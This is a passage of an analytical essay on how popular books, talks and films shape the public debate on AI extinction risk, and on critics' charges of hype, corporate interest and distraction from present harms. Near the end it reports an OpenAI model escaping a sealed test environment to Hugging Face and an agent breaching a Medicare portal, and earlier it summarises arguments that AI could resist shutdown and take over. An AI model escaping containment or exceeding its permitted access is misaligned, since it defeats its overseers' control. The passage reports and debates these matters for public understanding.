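# Who frames the public debate on AI risk? Critiques of its popular books and talks, and the evidence

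## The books, talks and warnings, and the questions that evidence can settle

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines growing beyond human control in the 1950s and 1960s, but for decades only a few researchers, philosophers and science fiction writers discussed the subject. It reached a wider public after 2014 through a few books, talks, open letters and films, and interviews with the people behind them.

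Critics say that a handful of authors, speakers and company insiders have come to set the terms of the public debate about AI. Defenders answer that many AI researchers share the concern, and that researchers' views vary far more than the famous voices suggest. In saying so, defenders concede that those voices are an imperfect guide to the field, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They still dispute how much this matters, a question that quantitative evidence can partly answer.

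### The works and their reach

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Bostrom argued that the first such system might gain enough power to determine humanity's future, so people need to work out how to control it before anyone builds it. The book was a New York Times bestseller, but its readers inside the industry may have mattered more than its sales. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI politics publication Transformer, says the book was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

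Bostrom made the case in a TED talk in 2015, and the podcaster Sam Harris gave another in 2016. Each talk has drawn well over a million views. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a TED talk in 2023. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has warned about AI for about two decades. By 2023, long podcasts suited the argument better, since hosts such as Lex Fridman gave Yudkowsky several hours.

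In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Yudkowsky thought this far too little. He wrote in *TIME* that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected the death of "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth". John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore who by his own account had known nothing about AI, came across the article. Transformer reported that he now runs a nonprofit that spreads the warning. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, together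 with hundreds of researchers. These signatures measure support, but we can infer little from them about how many people read the letters.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues. In a summary that a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they predicted that superhuman AI would change the next decade more than the Industrial Revolution changed its own time. In the story, a leading company uses AI to automate AI research, and progress runs away within about a year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity loses, and one in which a slowdown keeps people in control. The AI Futures Project reported that within weeks almost a million people had visited the site and 166,000 had watched one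 podcast interview about it.

The AI 2027 scenario changed somewhat as others retold it. The forecasters explained that 2027 was close to their single most likely date, but that the midpoint of their forecasts was later. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, introduced Kokotajlo to a general audience as "herald of the apocalypse", with a forecast that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027. Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat that he had read the paper. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critique reposted on the forum LessWrong, cites the Vance interview to support its complaint that readers broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about careless AI development.

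Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) published the bluntest of these works, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. They argued that the title is literally true of any superintelligence made with something like current methods, and that governments should therefore stop its development by treaty. Nate Soares is MIRI's president. A LessWrong user reported in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* that the book ranked seventh for print and electronic nonfiction combined and eighth for hardcover nonfiction. These ranks depend on what else sold that week and don't show how many copies were sold.

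The interviews seem to have reached more people than the book. MIRI (2025) said in its 2025 fundraising appeal that the authors' appearances had been viewed millions of times, and its December newsletter (2025) lists CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and Ezra Klein's podcast among the outlets. An organisation asking for donations has a reason to describe its reach generously, but MIRI also reported in the appeal that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book had earned. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recalled in an anniversary post, *One Year Closer*, that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of the book in Congress.

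*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and chief executives what kind of world his child will grow up in, and ends up believing that both catastrophe and great benefit are possible. The film opened in 786 American theatres in March. It took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in all, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At about twelve dollars a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people. Streaming may have added many more. Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary 'The AI Doc' Sets September Netflix Release*, gave its US Netflix release date as 15 September. The film was not among that week's ten most-watched English-language films in The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026), where tenth place had 2.2 million views (hours watched divided by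 running time). But the list counts worldwide viewing, so a film released in one country could draw a respectable audience and still miss it.

Site visits, video views, bestseller ranks and ticket sales cannot be compared directly, but it seems fairly clear that the works of 2025 reached fewer people than the conversations about them did. Many people will have met the argument in a form chosen by a host, an editor or a maker of short clips.

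### The argument they share

Several companies are trying to build AI that exceeds people at almost every mental task. They train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing it line by line, so nobody can read off its goals or guarantee that they are the ones its makers wanted. Whatever its goals are, a system that plans far ahead will tend to achieve them better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It could destroy people without hating them, just as people have driven other species to extinction while pursuing their own goals. If the system is also far more capable than its makers, they would lose any contest with it, and because the loss would be permanent, they could not try again to build it properly.

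According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend three of these steps at length: that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer found that they mostly assume two further premises, namely that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs before acting. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is over the premise about goals. Most people picture a much better ChatGPT that answers questions and has no goals of its own, rather than a hostile machine they could outwit.

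Confidence in catastrophe varies widely across these works. *AI 2027* has an ending in which humanity survives. Yudkowsky told a reporter that the chance of AI killing him was 99.5 percent, as The New York Times (2025) reported in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. People in the field call such a number a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe. They often give it without a date or the assumptions behind it. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent is an unconditional prediction, but someone could fully accept the conditional claim in the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and still give a low p(doom) because they expect nobody to build such an AI. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a lay reader from Spain finished the book unpersuaded, suggested a risk of about one in five, and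 called even that absurdly high.

### Books on the other side

Several popular books argue the opposite case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that many AI products do not work as sold, especially those meant to predict what individuals will do, and devoted a chapter to why the extinction argument does not convince them. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treated predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two kinds of hype for the same products. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compared OpenAI to a colonial power because of its demand for other people's data, labour and land. Becker (2025), in *More Everything Forever*, attacked Silicon Valley's visions of space colonies, immortality and superintelligent servants as bad science and a grab for power.

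*The Nerd Reich is a New York Times Bestseller!* (Duran, 2026) announced that one such book, Duran's first, had entered the hardcover nonfiction list at number three. The book is about the anti-democratic politics of technology billionaires, and it ranked five places above the position reported for Yudkowsky and Soares on the same list a year earlier. The comparison is weak because the weeks were different and Duran's subject is wider than AI, but it does count against any claim that books by people who fear extinction dominate the bestseller list.

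The documentaries split in the same way. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which traces AI's history back to eugenics, premiered at the same Sundance festival as Roher's *The AI Doc*, and Bender gave interviews for both. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) praised Veatch's film as historically grounded and dismissed Roher's as "hype of the doomer-booster variety". ("Doomer" is an often hostile label for someone who thinks AI catastrophe likely.) Bender and Timnit Gebru, another prominent critic of the industry, both appear in *The AI Doc*, but Muldowney and Bender object to how Roher arranged the interviews. People who fear extinction come first, enthusiasts answer them, and everyone else has to respond to a question that has already been set.

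### Frames and agendas

Media scholars would call this a dispute about the film's frame, meaning how it selects what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. In some cases, suicidal young people confided in a chatbot and it discouraged them from seeking help. The reviewer for The Argument cites these cases as evidence that companies cannot reliably make an AI behave as intended, which would be a far more serious fault in a stronger system. Another writer could blame the same deaths on a careless company that owes the families damages, and both accounts could be factually accurate.

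Two communities have formed around these views of AI. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing harm from AI, though people often use the term only for work on catastrophic harm from advanced systems. AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many people work on both, and the labels describe what people usually focus on better than they describe opposed beliefs.

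Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think about, rather than what they conclude. A listener who hears Yudkowsky for two hours, rejects his argument and spends the evening explaining why has still spent that time thinking about extinction. MIRI made a claim of this kind when it wrote that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentions rogue superintelligence, which could be true even if the book changed nobody's mind.

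### Two accusations and four questions

Critics often conflate the charge that a few people dominate the debate with the charge that those people mislead. Some testimony supports the first. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply by a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, describes the AI safety community as having one central figure, Yudkowsky, but no unifying text. Transformer, which is much more sympathetic to that community, says that Yudkowsky, Soares and the Berkeley circle around them have arguably shaped the conversation about existential risk more than anyone else.

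Even if a small group does frame the public debate on AI risk, its members could still be right about AI. Adding more speakers would not prevent error, since they could all repeat the same mistake. A speaker can mislead the public about what AI will do or about what researchers think it will do. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused". If so, someone who heard only from Yudkowsky would get the wrong idea of the field even if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about AI.

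Whether superintelligence would kill everyone is a question for computer science and philosophy, and counting newspaper quotations can't answer it. The dispute over who frames the debate is easier to resolve because it divides into four questions that evidence can settle.

1. Who is heard? Counts of the people whom journalists quote and the risks they report bear on this most directly, and fieldwork and publication records help to explain where the ideas came from. Histories of single warnings, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation, can suggest why one spreads and another sinks.

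2. Who pays? Grant databases, tax filings and lobbying disclosures record the money behind books, films, institutes and campaigns, including money that goes to the other side. Funding can explain why the public hears an argument often, but it cannot tell anyone whether the argument is sound.

3. Are audiences moved? The best evidence comes from experiments that show a warning to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Polls repeated over the years reveal whether opinion shifted, although they rarely isolate the cause.

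4. Do the voices heard represent researchers? Surveys that put the same questions to a large sample of AI researchers bear on this, provided that enough of them reply and that the survey's authors have defined sensibly who counts as a researcher.

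## Arguments that extinction talk serves AI companies and crowds out present harms

Critics give several reasons for objecting to how much the public hears about extinction. Some think that AI companies promote such talk on purpose because it advertises their products and delays regulation. Others accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere, but argue that the companies have profited from the alarm anyway. A third argument, which doesn't depend on the companies' motives or gains, is that attention is limited, so a speculative danger takes it away from harm that is already happening. Writers often merge these arguments in a single article, but the premises differ, so a reply that refutes one can leave another unaffected or even strengthen it.

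### Warnings as advertising and delay

One can set out the charge of a deliberate strategy as follows:

1. AI companies gain when investors and customers believe that their products are enormously powerful, and lose when governments regulate the harm those products already do.
2. Talk of extinction makes the products look powerful and draws politicians away from existing harm.
3. Company leaders understand this, and promote such talk because of it.
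4. Therefore their warnings are salesmanship and lobbying, and give the public little reason to believe in the danger.

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction work as advertising for AI. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* drew a parallel with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that many people blamed for using Facebook data to swing the Brexit vote and the American election of 2016. Everyone who repeated that story was in effect promoting Facebook, since advertisers would love a machine that persuasive. Investors and engineers might feel the same about a machine that can become superintelligent. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks, and Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applied it to warnings from Anthropic's staff. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy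 sales pitch*, observed that software able to end civilisation could presumably handle a customer's email.

The fullest argument about delay comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, began with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than dispute the findings directly. Other industries copied them, and experts for Meta and YouTube were still using this tactic in early 2026, when the companies were accused of designing addictive products. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about a hypothetical harm so large that the documented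 ones look small beside it, and then suggest that only they can control it.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and some other executives signed the pause letter, but none of them paused. That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken the Act.

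The comparison with tobacco also shows how odd the alleged strategy would be. Cigarette makers did not tell people that smoking might kill them, and Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry has always played down the danger of its reactors. If frightening the public were good for business, some other industry should have discovered it by now. A critic can answer that AI, unlike cigarettes, becomes more useful as it becomes more dangerous, since an AI that could outwit a government could also do a great deal of profitable work. This seems right about investors but is less convincing about politicians, who might respond to a frightening product by taking it away from its makers. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* drew roughly that conclusion from the companies' warnings.

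The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its success would have prompted new fears and new legislation at about the same time even if no company had planned it. A nonprofit organised the March letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 with rules on AI in hiring, policing and lending, so any plan in 2023 to block such rules failed there. The executives who signed carried on building AI, which shows that signing required little of them, but refusing to stop alone is consistent with thinking that all companies should stop.

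Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of their internal papers. A memo showing that an AI company's executives planned to use talk of extinction to sell a model or stall a bill would be strong evidence for premise 3. Kayser-Bril has no such memo, and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked than that they secretly agreed on it. That is more believable, but it leaves little support for the premise, because people can sincerely believe something and also notice that it is convenient.

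Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing shows how hard it is to infer motives from public documents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the filing's risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, was next on Mills's list with 50,400 words. Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so legal caution probably explains much of the length.

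The founders' letter in the same filing is better evidence of salesmanship. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quoted the founders as saying that they started Anthropic in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In that letter, the danger is a reason to buy the shares. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had told investors at length about the risks to them and had told everyone else little. That is a strange omission for a company intent on advertising its product's dangers.

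### Replies to the charge of a plot

Alexander (2026) answered these accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He helped write *AI 2027*, so he is defending his own side. His most concrete point is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed strategy on AI risk with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared companies would race each other and neglect safety. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

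Amodei can hardly have invented a belief in 2013 to sell a product that Anthropic released a decade later. But a company can promote a sincere belief when it helps the business and keep quiet when it doesn't. Altman's record fits that suspicion fairly well. He spoke less about extinction as OpenAI grew, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention it. Perhaps he had used the fear to attract donors and engineers and no longer needed it, or perhaps he was still worried but investors and lawyers had made him more careful. Either way, he did not seem to think in 2024 that talking about extinction would sell subscriptions.

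A second reply is that experts outside the companies are worried too. Alexander cites the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. He describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, which is a little generous, since Hinton worked at Google until the resignation that made his warnings famous. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried. So the fear does not depend on having AI to sell, which weakens the inference from "the companies benefit" to "the danger is invented". But this evidence does not show that the public hears Hinton and Altman equally often, or for the same reasons.

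Some employees have also risked or given up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, probably gave up millions. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from raising safety concerns with officials. If such warnings were advertising for AI companies, employees would be unlikely to sacrifice their savings to give them, and employers would be unlikely to try to silence them.

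This evidence is strongest when the employer objected. Evan Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, and Jacobin treated his statement as approved by the company. Anthropic says it exists because careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do. An Anthropic employee who says in public that AI might kill everyone therefore isn't clearly contradicting the company's message, even if the employee is sincere. Jacobin accepted that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but objected to what the belief was used to justify.

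In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. According to Alexander, the most popular theory of a plot is regulatory capture, in which large companies call for rules that only they can satisfy. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against that theory but much weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's, because a company that wanted public fear but not regulation would talk about catastrophe in interviews and then oppose the bill.

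Many of the people who warn of extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares among them, want AI companies to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, wrote that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should probably quit, and preferably say why. He disagreed with Alexander about whether to focus on telling companies to stop unilaterally, but noted that both of them support a global pause. It would be odd to describe calls to quit or pause as marketing. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, found signs that industry insiders and political groups were promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, while conceding that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. If part of the industry is trying to discredit fear of AI, that fear cannot benefit the whole industry equally.

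It is therefore more plausible to accuse one company of a plot at one moment than to accuse "AI companies" in general. A critic could test the accusation by checking whether a company's leaders talk more about extinction before they raise money or face a vote on regulation, and less afterwards. Serazio observed that the alarm of autumn 2026 came as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. One such coincidence doesn't prove much, given how often AI companies raise money, but a pattern over ten years would be hard to dismiss.

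### Sincere alarm that enriches the companies

Serazio called the warnings part of a sales pitch, "intentional or not", and for some critics the intention hardly matters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has doubted for years that current methods lead to superintelligence. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that many people at the companies are truly afraid, but he concluded that a decade of such talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

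The argument does without any premise about motives:

1. Warnings about superintelligence persuaded some founders, donors and engineers that it was possible and would matter enormously.
2. Some of these people responded by starting, funding or joining AI companies.
3. Without the warnings, those companies would have been fewer, smaller or later.
4. Therefore the alarm enriched the companies and hastened the thing it warned against, whatever the people who raised it wanted.

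*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) gives a history that supports the first two premises. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Jaan Tallinn, another donor to the same circle, was also an early investor in DeepMind. Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference in 2015, and within months they helped found OpenAI.

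Much of the later money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. Its donors fund much AI safety work. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI, citing safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. They soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the movement's largest donors. From 2015, the heads of AI companies also recruited at effective altruist conferences.

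Landau-Taylor says that people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them then the head of MIRI, why their publicity would not simply inspire others to build AI faster. He recalls that both knew the objection and thought that outcome entirely plausible. Alexander cites Amodei's discussion with Yudkowsky that same year to prove that Amodei's fear was sincere. The discussion does help to prove that, and it is the best reply to the charge of a plot. But it also supports the charge of unintended help, because it places the future head of an AI company among the people who were raising the alarm, as Landau-Taylor's history would predict.

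The third premise is much harder to establish. In a comment on the LessWrong post *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one investor in Anthropic answered that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded the company instead. This is a reasonable defence of an investment made in 2021, but it works less well for DeepMind, which sought money around 2010, when hardly any investor took general-purpose AI seriously. But much of the essential research came from outside DeepMind. Google's own engineers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and somebody would surely have tried to make money from it. The alarm may well have decided which companies led the field and brought their work forward by some years, but it is much less likely that no such companies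 would have existed without it.

Marcus also claims that venture capitalists put in billions more every time somebody says AI will kill everyone. He offers no figures, and the limited evidence points the other way. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on from the subject after 2023 and started using AI to plan children's birthday parties. It gives no count to support this impression, but if the impression is even roughly right, investment in AI kept growing after talk of extinction had faded. Meta has spent enormous sums on AI, although Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. The history therefore supports the argument best for a few dozen founders and donors before 2022, and rather poorly for today's investors. Those founders met the idea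 in essays, at small conferences and through friends, most of them before any book or talk brought it to a wide public.

Companies can also benefit in ways other than investment. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. A government that thinks a technology could kill everyone would probably be reluctant to let many people have it. Landau-Taylor predicts that if campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide the future, the government will develop it for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

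Marcus has himself raised alarms about AI. He signed the pause letter but not the statement on extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). In 2026 he listed that letter among the publicity successes of the people he was criticising. Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reports that he still expects AI to cause deaths and thinks self-regulation is inadequate. His position is coherent if warnings about lesser disasters lead to regulation while warnings about extinction lead to investment, but that difference would need evidence.

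Three kinds of evidence would help to test whether extinction talk serves AI companies. Investors' internal papers could show whether they cited superintelligence as a reason to buy or discussed only revenue and growth. Funding records could show whether investment jumped after prominent warnings, or followed product launches and was not visibly affected by the warnings. For the early years, historians could ask founders and first employees what they would have done if they had never read Bostrom or Yudkowsky, although people's answers to such hypothetical questions are not very reliable.

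### The distraction argument

Perhaps the most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. Critics argue that politicians, journalists and the public have limited attention for the risks of AI, so the more they give to extinction, the less they have for discrimination, misinformation and other present harms. This argument does not depend on whether companies profit from the alarm, but Marx (2026) combined the two charges in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, arguing that tales of rogue AI impress investors while the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves.

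Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the popular versions into something more exact. Most of them are philosophers, and one, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. They drew on an editorial in *Nature*, statements by critics such as Timnit Gebru, and a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad. Their reconstruction is:

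1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment;
   - (b) it lets technology executives dominate discussions of public policy while they advocate self-regulation;
   - (c) it leads AI corporations to frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) it leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on AI that does not yet exist.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
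3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone if it occurred. Read strictly, premise 1 is false if even one of the effects is missing. It is fairer to assess the effects separately, since a critic could rely on any single effect that diverts attention.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues saw no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and thought ChatGPT explained both the investment and the fear. They are probably right about the boom itself, but "no evidence" is too strong over a longer period, because people who feared superintelligence helped found and fund OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Swoboda and colleagues added that more investment need not distract from present harms, because some of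 it can pay for work on them. Some of it can, but investment in AI products presumably also increases whatever harm the products do.

Swoboda and colleagues answered the claim that executives dominate the debate by pointing out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the statement on extinction. But a list of signatures is a poor guide to who gets heard, because a reporter may quote one chief executive and ignore hundreds of professors. Their better argument is that executives were also powerful in debates over tobacco and energy, where they played risks down, so their prominence in AI policy probably comes from money and position rather than from anything they say about extinction. In her September 2023 speech, von der Leyen did move directly from the fear of extinction to praise for voluntary rules, but nobody knows whether she would have favoured those rules any less if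 the statement had never appeared.

The finding on corporate framing is the most out of date. Swoboda and colleagues found only limited evidence that corporations steer discussion towards the future. They pointed out that in 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That example shows how a company responds to a scandal, not what it raises when it can choose the subject. Ortutay reported that by the autumn of 2026 Amodei was warning that AI might within six to twelve months direct a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet, and was calling for companies to slow down together. At least one large company, Anthropic, therefore now frames public discussion around future danger, though it also told investors about cyberattacks and misinformation in the same filing.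 Swoboda and colleagues were surely right that frightening people about future AI is a risky way to avoid regulation of current systems.

Legislation offers the clearest evidence against the distraction argument, at least in America. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Two hand-picked examples don't show what legislatures do in general, and Kayser-Bril's account of Brussels supports the distraction argument. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 as a barrier to American innovation, so in that case the wish to win an economic race, rather than the fear of extinction, pushed aside protections against present harm.

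Premise 2 depends on attention being scarce. Swoboda and colleagues argued that attention is not always zero-sum, and that worry about one risk from AI can spread to others. They cited work by Erich Grunewald showing that searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had held steady or grown while extinction was in the news. But they might have grown more without the talk of extinction. If newspapers ran 100 stories on biased algorithms one year and 150 the next, but would have run 200 had nobody mentioned extinction, then extinction displaced 50 stories even though coverage grew. An experiment can test for this by comparing people who read about extinction with people who don't. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading warnings of extinction did not make people less concerned about present harms. This result may not extend to newspapers, because a reader can worry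 about two things at once more easily than a newspaper can find space for both.

Swoboda and colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, makes sense for reducing discrimination but may do nothing about a superintelligence. They judged the distraction argument largely unsupported, which seems fair given the evidence they had, but that evidence was thin on both sides.

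Calling extinction risk a "distraction" assumes that the danger is small or that attention would do nothing to reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute both assumptions. Someone who thinks the danger is serious could accept all the critics' premises about limited attention and conclude that present harms should get less of it.

Google searches are poor evidence of whether extinction talk displaces attention to present harms, because searching for one topic doesn't stop people from searching for another. Committee hours, officials' time and foundations' budgets are closer to fixed. The distraction argument would be much stronger if records showed a ministry moving staff from discrimination cases to advanced AI models, or a committee dropping a bill on deepfakes for one on catastrophes. It would be weaker if bills on present harms advanced just as quickly in the places and years where politicians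 talked most about extinction.

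## Arguments about expertise, and whether famous authors speak for the field

How much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is, and few ministers or reporters can judge that without relying on others. Some critics say they wrongly trust AI company staff, who know how to build the technology but have no special insight into how it might kill everyone. Others object that a few famous authors are treated as speaking for the whole field. These complaints need separate evidence, because an engineer could represent the views of every other engineer and still be a poor guide to biology.

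### Trusting the people who build AI

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had hardly asked where the latest warnings came from, because they assumed that the people making AI must know best. He quoted Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, a person can become an expert largely through media coverage. One programme introduces a guest as an insider, others invite them because of that appearance, and viewers soon take them for an authority on anything AI might do.

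Ball (2026) had given examples a month earlier in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. CNN asked Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, how AI could wipe people out. Coxon pointed to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Ball objected that he could have made up that story himself, without any inside knowledge. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade "not unreasonable". The presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." and didn't ask how anybody had arrived at the number.

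These do sound like poor interviews, but insiders may still know something useful. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI see models before the public does, and they know which safety tests went badly and how careful their colleagues are. An interviewer could have asked Coxon what he had seen there that outsiders had not.

Ball went further and argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable. He mentioned Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade astonishes people who develop drugs. A better reason for caution is probably that people who expect AI to change everything are much more likely to apply to AI companies than people who think it is overrated. A company's staff might therefore agree with each other whatever the evidence showed. But critics are also a selected group, because a publisher who wants a book about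 AI hype won't commission it from someone who expects superintelligence by 2030.

Technical experience can't settle the question, because people who have it disagree. *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026) is an interview with a computer scientist and entrepreneur who has worked on AI since around 1980 and thinks the real risks lie elsewhere. Anyone who wanted to trust the people who have built AI would have to choose between Hinton and Kaplan, or Hinton and Yann LeCun.

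The Hugging Face incident shows that experts can agree on what happened but disagree about what it means. Ball relied on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, took a similar view of another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal. He argued that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse.

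Mitchell blames OpenAI, which seems right, but that explanation offers little comfort to anyone worried about stronger models. The Argument's reviewer had already doubted that companies would follow a perfect plan for containing a superintelligence, even if security specialists wrote one, and in this case OpenAI left a security gap without noticing.

### What a forecaster of extinction has to know

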